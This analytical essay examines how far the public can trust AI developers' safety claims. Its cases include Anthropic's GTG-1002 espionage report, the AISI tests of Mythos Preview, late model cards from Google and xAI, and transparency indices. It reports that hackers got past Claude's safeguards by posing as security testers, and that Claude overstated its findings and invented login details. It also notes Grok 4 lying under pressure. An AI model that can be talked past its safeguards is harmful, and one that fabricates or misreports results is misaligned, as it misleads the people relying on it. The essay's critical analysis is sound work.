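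Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80–90% of the "tactical" work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It inferred this from the speed of the operation, which peaked at several requests per second, and from the fact that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, but Anthropic did not publish the logs.

It also did not define a unit of tactical work. In one task the report gives as an example, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and a person for 2–10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. Claude's share of the time would be between 86% and 99% in both, so the 80–90% figure may refer to something else.

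The figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had done it. As an invented example, suppose the attacks took 100 hours of work, 85 of them done by Claude, and people spent 200 hours building the software. Claude then did 85% of the tactical work but only 28% of all the work (85 / 300). Its share of the total would rise if the hackers reused the software on more targets.

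Anthropic included some unflattering facts. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms who were testing their clients' defences. Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up login details, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic also published a shorter post under the same title for general readers. The post originally said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The first version may therefore have overstated the speed about a thousandfold. Specialists might have found the original figure suspicious, but general readers were unlikely to spot the mistake.

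### Why security specialists wanted indicators

Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses the hackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these indicators to see whether the same hackers have attacked them. Anthropic's report included no indicators, and it described the hackers' tools as mostly standard and freely available without naming them.

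Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing security products could already detect the techniques. The technology site The Stack reported that a specialist known as djnn had said the paper "smells like bullshit" because it didn't explain who was at risk or how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. The Stack contrasted the paper with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that hackers with suspected links to China were using language models, but it had published indicators.

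Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had information-sharing agreements with. Some specialists could therefore have checked parts of the story, but the critics quoted in the press don't seem to have been among them. Companies can have good reasons for keeping indicators private, since publishing them shows hackers what to change and may help people identify the victims. But BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

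A victim could have used indicators to confirm a break-in, but they wouldn't have answered the most important question, which was whether Claude or a person had done most of the work. To answer that, outsiders would need something like the prompts and logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for this kind of evidence. She wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were.

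Some specialists found the story implausible. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that hackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic had not described the deception in enough detail for Tentler to try it himself. Publishing the prompts would have answered him better, but it would also have helped other hackers.

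Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, unless they wanted to be noticed. Klein's evidence for a Chinese connection included overlaps with earlier hackers' infrastructure, the choice of targets, activity during office hours and a pause during a Chinese holiday. He told CyberScoop there was more evidence he couldn't disclose.

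Specialists who remembered an earlier claim about Claude also had a reason to doubt the espionage report before they opened it. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, wrote in a post that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting." The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and its fix. According to The Stack, Clinton then explained that he had written the post for a broad audience of non-experts.

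Not every specialist was sceptical. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told a congressional hearing in December that the techniques might not be new but the automation was a meaningful change (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Rob Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, treated the campaign as established fact.

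### How politicians used the report

Members of Congress mostly took Anthropic's account as true. In November, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic to testify. Their announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), describes the incident as proof of what hackers can do even when AI companies maintain strong safeguards. A security specialist might have asked how strong the safeguards were, since hackers had talked their way past them.

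Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director that Claude had executed 80–90% of the operation "without any human involvement." They didn't mention the invented login details or the points at which people had to approve the next step. But they also asked when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether officials knew of similar cases. People who can't judge technical evidence can still check a company's conduct by asking such questions, provided somebody answers them.

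Details changed as the story spread, even in specialists' accounts. CyberScoop reported that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions. Lee wrote of about 30 US targets, and Coates's written testimony also placed the targets across the United States. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified that the targets were systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies. Each of these changes made the attack sound larger or more focused on the United States.

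Politicians also drew lessons that fit their existing views. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House committee, argued that the United States should use AI in its own cyber defences. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for tougher regulation of AI. They evidently believed the report, but this doesn't show they trusted Anthropic more after reading it, because someone can believe a company's account of an attack and still blame the company for making it possible.

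### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer regulation towards their own interests and away from the public's. The Stack reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

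The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* adds that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October, a month before the espionage report came out. Dave Lee's (2025) *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* explains that Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. His accusation was therefore about Anthropic's general behaviour, not its evidence on GTG-1002.

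LeCun is an authority on machine learning, but not necessarily on network intrusions. At the time, his employer also published open models and stood to lose from the rules he feared. But hostility to Anthropic doesn't seem to have motivated him. When the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos 5 in June 2026, he compared the decision to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He apparently objects to restrictions on access regardless of who benefits from them.

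The espionage report recommends that companies share information about threats, improve detection and strengthen their safeguards. It doesn't ask for restrictions on open models. A month later, however, Graham told Congress that the government should expand its testing of AI models for national-security risks and that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to advanced chips. Small developers might find compulsory testing harder to afford than Anthropic would, and chip restrictions would hold back its Chinese competitors. LeCun was therefore right that the incident was useful to Anthropic in Washington, but a company can lobby with a true story, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the incident.

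### Later evidence about AI-run attacks

Graham partly conceded the specialists' main points in his testimony to Congress. He said that the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques, that Claude had often made things up, and that the attack still needed a human operator at several stages. He also estimated that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. This estimate is more useful than the 80–90% figure because it compares the operation with how people would otherwise have done it, but it was preliminary and came from Anthropic.

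In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large team of researchers with advisers from more than 30 countries, reported growing evidence that hackers use AI in real attacks. But it drew on analyses by AI companies, so it was only partly independent of them. According to TechInformed, it also concluded that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps without human help.

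Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible. Readers who thought in November that hackers would soon automate most of an attack can now be more confident of that, but they still have little besides Anthropic's word that GTG-1002 had already done so.

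Anthropic's reports have become easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) claims that GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of hacker the company investigated. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage operation, Anthropic named the malware, included a section for indicators of compromise and mentioned a Microsoft report on the same method of attack. Specialists can compare these details with their own records. Anthropic didn't attribute the change to criticism of its earlier report, and outsiders still depend on the company for the claim that AI did most of the work.

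### Mythos Preview and the decision to withhold it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to secure the world's most important software with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. These partners would have access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had found the model extremely effective at discovering vulnerabilities, weaknesses in software that hackers can exploit. The partners were supposed to fix as many as possible before hackers had similar tools.

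Anthropic planned to release equally capable models more widely once it had better safeguards. Willison, who had been amused by the Claude Opus 4 system card, took this warning seriously. He called the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

The obvious precedent was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text at scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and by then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Many people criticised the delay as overcautious, as Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* notes. The criticism seems fair for GPT-2 itself, which was far weaker than the models companies now offer to everyone. But nobody knows what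 would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't prove that the delay was pointless. The episode still gave later sceptics an example of a developer that had called its model dangerous and then released it without disaster.

### What the AI Security Institute found

An outside body could test the claim about Mythos Preview, unlike the one about GTG-1002. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and used two kinds of test. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking exercises in which the solver must find hidden text. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an attacker must complete many steps in the right order. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

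AISI published its first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In May it tested a newer version, and Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Test | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | Mythos Preview, April | Solved 73% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Averaged 16 of 32 steps |
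| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; averaged 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, a second range | Newer Mythos Preview, May | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |

No model could solve the expert challenges before April 2025, and none had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones, at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at hacking.

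Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate of about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap so much that the results on The Last Ones alone can't show that the newer version was better (a standard test for small samples gives p = 0.37). The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

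According to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, AISI also could not determine from the tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model was its skill at finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which is related to breaking into a simulated network but isn't the same.

Anthropic's partners can judge that skill better because they see the vulnerabilities in their own code. An article on Techdirt describes a meeting in mid-May where Microsoft engineers discussed the weaknesses Mythos was finding at an unprecedented rate. One engineer still asked whether the model had lived up to Anthropic's hype. If the partners published how many serious vulnerabilities they had confirmed, and how many they would have found without Mythos, outsiders could answer that question too. But some partners have invested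 in Anthropic or sell its models, so sceptics might not accept their word either.

### Whether the tests changed the argument

The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that governments wanted independent verification, and that AISI could compare Mythos fairly with earlier models because it had run the same tests on them since 2023. AISI's task was to measure what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

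AISI's results gave sceptics something to argue about besides Anthropic's honesty. Quinn cited the tests as a reason to think the question was still unsettled. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, an article for Airbus's security business, used them as a first glimpse of what the model could do, while warning security architects to look past the marketing. By contrast, critics of the espionage report had mostly complained that there was nothing to check.

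The research group Epoch AI describes another objection: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and releasing GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. People who make this argument accept that Mythos did well on the tests but doubt that Anthropic needed to withhold it. The argument is reasonable but not decisive. GPT-5.5 may have had safeguards that blocked the most harmful requests, and hackers may need more than a few weeks to make full use of a new tool. If Project Glasswing worked as intended, its partners would also have fixed some of the weaknesses hackers might have used.

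So the argument among specialists seems to have moved from whether the evidence existed to what it implied. This doesn't show that AISI changed anyone's mind, because most of the people who commented on Mythos had not commented on GTG-1002, and they were judging a different claim.

Some lay readers could have learned about the tests. Shah wrote on the website of ARY News, a Pakistani broadcaster, that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. A reader could easily miss that AISI had tested a newer version of the model, or that the networks were simulated. Other coverage for general readers, such as AInauten's *Anthropic just made AI scarier* (2026), concentrated on Anthropic's decision to limit access, which is easier to understand than a model completing 22 of 32 steps. In Verasight's June poll, more than half of Americans didn't know enough about the government's dispute with Anthropic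 to take a side, so probably very few had heard of AISI's tests.

### Candour, advertising and lobbying

As with the blackmail tests, a warning about what a model can do also makes the model sound powerful. The security researcher Daniel Card dismissed the espionage report as "marketing guff," and parts of it read like an advertisement. It claims that AI agents can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, advises security teams to use AI for defence, and says that Anthropic used Claude extensively in its own investigation. But it also discloses that Claude invented results and hackers got past its safeguards. Readers who emphasise different parts can reach opposite conclusions about the company's motives.

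Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic was equally likely to have mainly wanted to inform people or to advertise. As invented figures, assume an 80% chance that a company trying to inform would admit that its model made things up, and a 30% chance that an advertiser would. Assume also a 30% chance that the company trying to inform would leave out the indicators, and an 80% chance that the advertiser would. The calculation treats the two clues as independent.

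| What the reader notices | Chance that the company mainly wanted to inform |
| --- | --- |
| Only that there was a report | 50% |
| The admission that Claude made things up | 73% |
| The missing indicators | 27% |
| Both | 50% |

The best-informed reader, who noticed both clues, ends up with the same estimate as someone who noticed neither, while readers who noticed only one disagree sharply with each other. If the best-informed reader then learns that Anthropic shared the indicators privately, their absence from the report becomes weaker evidence that it was advertising, and the reader's estimate rises again.

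Outside testing shows whether a developer's warning is true or exaggerated, but it is less useful for showing whether the developer was being candid or advertising. A developer with something to hide would not welcome an open test, but one that wants to advertise a truly powerful model should be glad to have a government institute confirm its power. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that Anthropic was honest about the model's abilities, but they do little to show that it withheld the model out of concern for others.

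Giving up sales is better evidence of concern, because a company that was only advertising would want the sales. Anthropic presumably lost revenue by restricting Mythos Preview, though it would have lost less if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone or if exclusivity made its other models more attractive. On 6 October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to advanced hacking abilities at three levels. This fits its original plan to widen access gradually, but a company that had used scarcity to build demand could have done the same. Anthropic's internal sales forecasts from April would help to distinguish between these explanations.

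To judge whether a company's warning is lobbying, readers can check whether the company asks for rules that would burden it as much as its competitors, and whether it keeps asking when the rules work against its interests. It would also help to know whether the company issues warnings when no legislation is under discussion. Anthropic's two warnings were both about its own models, so it deserves less suspicion than a company that warned only about risks its competitors posed.

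The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that a reputation for building dangerous models can hurt a developer. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned that the government's actions could weaken American cyber defences. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, feared the crackdown would set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. If Anthropic's warnings made the crackdown more likely, they hurt the company more than its critics had assumed. But that harm is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it when it gave the warnings, and the immediate cause of the crackdown was reportedly a weakness in a later model's safeguards.

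## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: safety reports that came late or not at all

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to be open about testing and about any role that governments and other outsiders played in it.

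OpenAI was also late that year, as TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported.

| Model | Developer | Available | First safety report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | None planned, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
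| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, 42 days later |

The publication date of Grok 4's safety report is uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives only the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. But TIME's article about a letter of 29 August still said xAI had yet to release any safety report. Either the card went online after its printed date, or it attracted so little attention that a journalist writing about missing safety reports didn't find it.

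### Google's explanations

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming." The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow with the production launch. By then, according to TIME, Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

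Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had only a brief section on safety tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome." On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in the model's abilities in areas such as hacking, but none that it considered dangerous yet.

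If those results are right, anyone who took Google's silence as a sign of a dangerous model was mistaken. But for five weeks, the public used the model while no outsider could judge its safety from Google's own evidence.

Sixty British parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary and the Bishop of Oxford, signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (29 August 2025), the head of Google DeepMind. They called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." They wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model.

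Few of the signatories could have judged a test for hacking ability, but to see the delay they only had to compare when Google had promised to publish with when it did. Volunteers from PauseAI UK, a campaign group, had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign, so the signatures show that politicians were willing to object once somebody had pointed out the delay, but don't show that they had noticed it themselves. The letter also made Google look slightly worse than it was by dating the model card to "a month later," when the delay was 22 days, and by leaving out the longer document of 28 April.

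Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers." It then told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. Most people would have assumed from the first statement that the institute tested the model beforehand, when a bad result could still have delayed the launch. Someone had to know enough to ask about the timing before Google disclosed it.

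### xAI's rivals object

The day before xAI debuted Grok 4, the company's chatbot made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." Musk and his team didn't mention this in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

Researchers at competing developers noticed the missing card within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek usually publish one, Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless." *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Marks wondering which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

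Both men worked for companies that compete with xAI, and Barak's employer had itself published its card for Deep Research late. But anyone could check whether xAI had published a card, so people did not have to take their word for it.

xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about one. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals," but gave no results.

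The eventual card is seven pages long, excluding references, and some of its results would have interested specialists in July. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology, where human experts score 22.1%. On a test that puts models under pressure to lie, it contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions. xAI rated the overall risk as low because of its safeguards, which include filters for requests about biological weapons, but it doesn't say in the card whether those filters were running on 9 July. xAI has since published further cards, such as the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

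There is little evidence that ordinary users noticed either omission, and no pollster seems to have published a survey that asked them. Gemini's net trust in Morning Consult's tracking rose by 6 points in the year from April 2025, but the card was already late by then, so any earlier fall would not appear in the figures. Willison wrote that "absurd self-inflicted mistakes" like Grok's antisemitic episode do not build developer trust, and then added in a single sentence that Grok 4 didn't even have a model card. People need no background knowledge to be shocked by a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler, but they notice a missing model card only if they expected one.

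### The unravelling argument

In theory, silence should have hurt Google and xAI much more than it did. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument about sellers who know how good their products are. If buyers assume that a seller who discloses nothing has the worst product, every seller except the worst will want to disclose.

Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own score and can publish a truthful report at no cost. If nobody published, readers would give every developer the average score, 50, so all developers above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, and those above 25 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would keep halving the silent developers' average, to 12.5, then to 6.25, until only a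 developer at 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

Now suppose a share *s* of readers treats silence as average and always gives a silent developer 50, while the other readers infer correctly. If developers who score below *t* stay silent, their scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so the readers who infer correctly give them *t*/2.

A developer exactly at *t* must do equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet. If silence earned it more, developers slightly above *t* would keep quiet as well, and if silence earned it less, developers slightly below *t* would publish. Publishing earns it its true score, *t*. Silence earns it 50 from a share *s* of readers and *t*/2 from everyone else. So

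*t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*/2

Subtracting the second term on the right from both sides leaves *t* × (1 + *s*)/2 = 50*s*. Doubling both sides and dividing by 1 + *s* gives

*t* = 100*s* / (1 + *s*)

| Share of readers who treat silence as average | Developers who stay silent |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None except a developer at 0 |
| 1/4 | Lowest 20% |
| 1/2 | Lowest 33% |
| 3/4 | Lowest 43% |
| All | Lowest 50% |

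When half of readers are naive in this way, the third of developers that stay silent have an average safety of about 17. Naive readers trust them at 50, which is 33 points too high. Other readers' trust is right on average, but they trust the least safe of these developers too much and those just below the cutoff too little.

Even if every reader is naive, half of developers publish, because those that score above 50 still want readers to distinguish them from the average. Naivety alone therefore can't explain why most companies in an industry don't publish.

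### Whether people infer enough from silence

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a partner or stay silent, but could not lie. The partner then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the partner earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, and partners should take silence to mean 1.

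Senders revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and they benefited from hiding them because partners on average guessed too high when they saw no number. Senders who hid more numbers expected higher guesses, and those expectations were accurate on average. Partners became more sceptical when the researchers told them the true number after each round.

People who use AI seldom get feedback like this, which would require them to learn repeatedly what developers had found in undisclosed tests. The inference was also as easy as possible in the laboratory, because every partner knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to show it. The share of naive readers is probably larger among the public, most of whom don't know that a model card was due.

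Jin and colleagues' partners could all understand a number once they saw it. In Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (2003), uninformed customers can see that a seller has disclosed something but can't understand what it disclosed.

Publishing alone can't reliably win over uninformed customers. If it did, sellers of bad products would publish too, since these customers couldn't tell the difference. A good seller therefore gains only among informed customers, and if there are too few of them, it may not publish. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of customers can understand a system card, and that publishing one raises their rating of the developer from 50 to 90. The developer's average rating across all customers rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, which may not be worth a week's delay.

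Fishman and Hagerty find that when sellers would otherwise stay silent, compulsory disclosure helps informed customers at the seller's expense and leaves uninformed customers no better or worse off. This is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes a disclosure law will reassure the public directly. But their model doesn't include journalists or rating organisations, which could tell uninformed customers what informed ones have found.

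### Why AI developers don't unravel

The argument assumes that a seller knows the quality of its product, but an AI developer may not have run the relevant test, or may have run it badly. There is also no agreed scale from 0 to 100, so a developer can publish results from the tests its model did well on and leave out the others.

Publishing also has drawbacks. Careful testing takes time when competitors are about to launch, and a detailed account of what a model knows about viruses could help people who want to cause harm. A reasonably safe developer might stay silent for these reasons, so silence is weaker evidence of danger than it is in the theory. Even a true disclosure can mislead. Google's statement about the AI Security Institute was true, but it encouraged a false belief about when the testing took place.

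Developers can also publish late, which the simple version of the argument leaves out. A company that releases a model in March and its safety report in April gets its launch publicity before anyone can quote the report. Specialists will complain for a few weeks, but they eventually get the report.

Evidence from other industries fits the idea that companies often go unpunished for staying silent. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, by Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies, describes an August 2026 review of 1,002 of the largest US companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Just Capital looked for disclosures on nine subjects, such as human oversight of AI and its effect on jobs, and found none from 498 companies (49.7%). Only 10% had published a policy or principles on preventing harm, deception or manipulation. When Just Capital polled Americans in March for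 *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, preventing these was among their three highest priorities for AI.

If the formula applied here, about 99% of readers would have to treat a silent company as average for 49.7% of companies to stay silent. More likely, many of these companies have no policy to disclose or don't expect anyone to look for one.

Just Capital also asked 1,000 adults whether slowing AI development to evaluate each new model more carefully would increase their trust in AI models. Among daily users, 72% said it would, compared with 55% of all Americans. Regular users may care more about the products they depend on. They were also predicting how their own trust would change, and Google's and xAI's users don't seem to have left because a model was released before its evaluation.

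### Turning silence into a score

Someone who doesn't know that a report is missing can still understand a low mark. Two organisations publish marks for AI companies, and in both cases a company that discloses little tends to score badly. (Other researchers have scored companies on whether they keep their promises.)

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report on themselves and searched for the information when a company didn't, as with Anthropic and xAI. Companies could then respond and clarify their practices. Undisclosed information earns no point, so a company's silence in effect counts against it, as it would with Grossman and Milgrom's readers, but only in a score for transparency. One of the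 100 questions is whether the developer tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model. On a literal reading, a developer that publishes its model card 22 days late gets no point for that question.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Harder questions may explain part of the fall, because the researchers replaced many questions and made the criteria for several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

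A high score doesn't mean a company is safe. Only ten of the 100 questions are about a model's risks and its built-in safeguards, and others cover topics like water use and the cost of training. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a very high one. Under unravelling, the best companies should instead hurry to distinguish themselves. This pattern looks more like the hygiene factor in Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation, where poor transparency reduces trust in an organisation but good transparency does little to increase it.

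The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to measure safety itself. Seven specialists read evidence on 37 indicators and gave nine companies a grade in each of six areas, from current harms to the control of much more powerful AI. The evidence came from public sources up to 3 June 2026 and from a survey of the companies. Four of the nine didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

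| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey ranked lowest, averaging 0.58 against 1.83 for the others. Careless companies may also be less inclined to fill in surveys, so this doesn't show that failing to answer caused the low grades. Z.ai scored no higher than Alibaba, even though Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't.

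Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its customers can add the safety controls they need, so assessing only Mistral's own safeguards gives an incomplete picture. That is a fair point about safeguards but a weaker excuse for not publishing, since IBM and AI21 Labs also release open-weight models and averaged 81 on Stanford's index.

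Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute openly wants to create "reputational pressure." A reader who thinks such risks are exaggerated has little reason to accept an F from this panel. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers agreed about xAI.

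Lay readers could have come across the grades. The institute lists Fox News, The Guardian and The New York Times among the outlets that featured its 2025 editions. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported the Stanford scores ten months after their publication, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people have heard of either index, or whether a grade changed their trust in a company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If so, the index may influence developers by embarrassing them in front of one another, even if few of their customers see it.

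### What the law requires in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report by the day they deploy a new model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

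Google's "experimental" label would probably not be a defence under this law. Making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to claim about a release to hundreds of millions of people. But the law doesn't set a standard for the tests or require outside testing, so a short report on weak tests could comply. Developers may also remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

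The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't require them to publish the test results, only to send their documentation to regulators. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

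## The White House commitments and Anthropic's revised scaling policy: promises compared with conduct

California can now penalise a large developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but the commitments that developers made to the White House in 2023 were not legally binding. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments that July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

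In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 items, such as whether a company gets outsiders to try to make its models misbehave. They gave a company one point for an item if the company itself had published evidence of it by the end of 2024, and no points otherwise.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, would have agreed on about 50%, so many of the scores depended on judgement.

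| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
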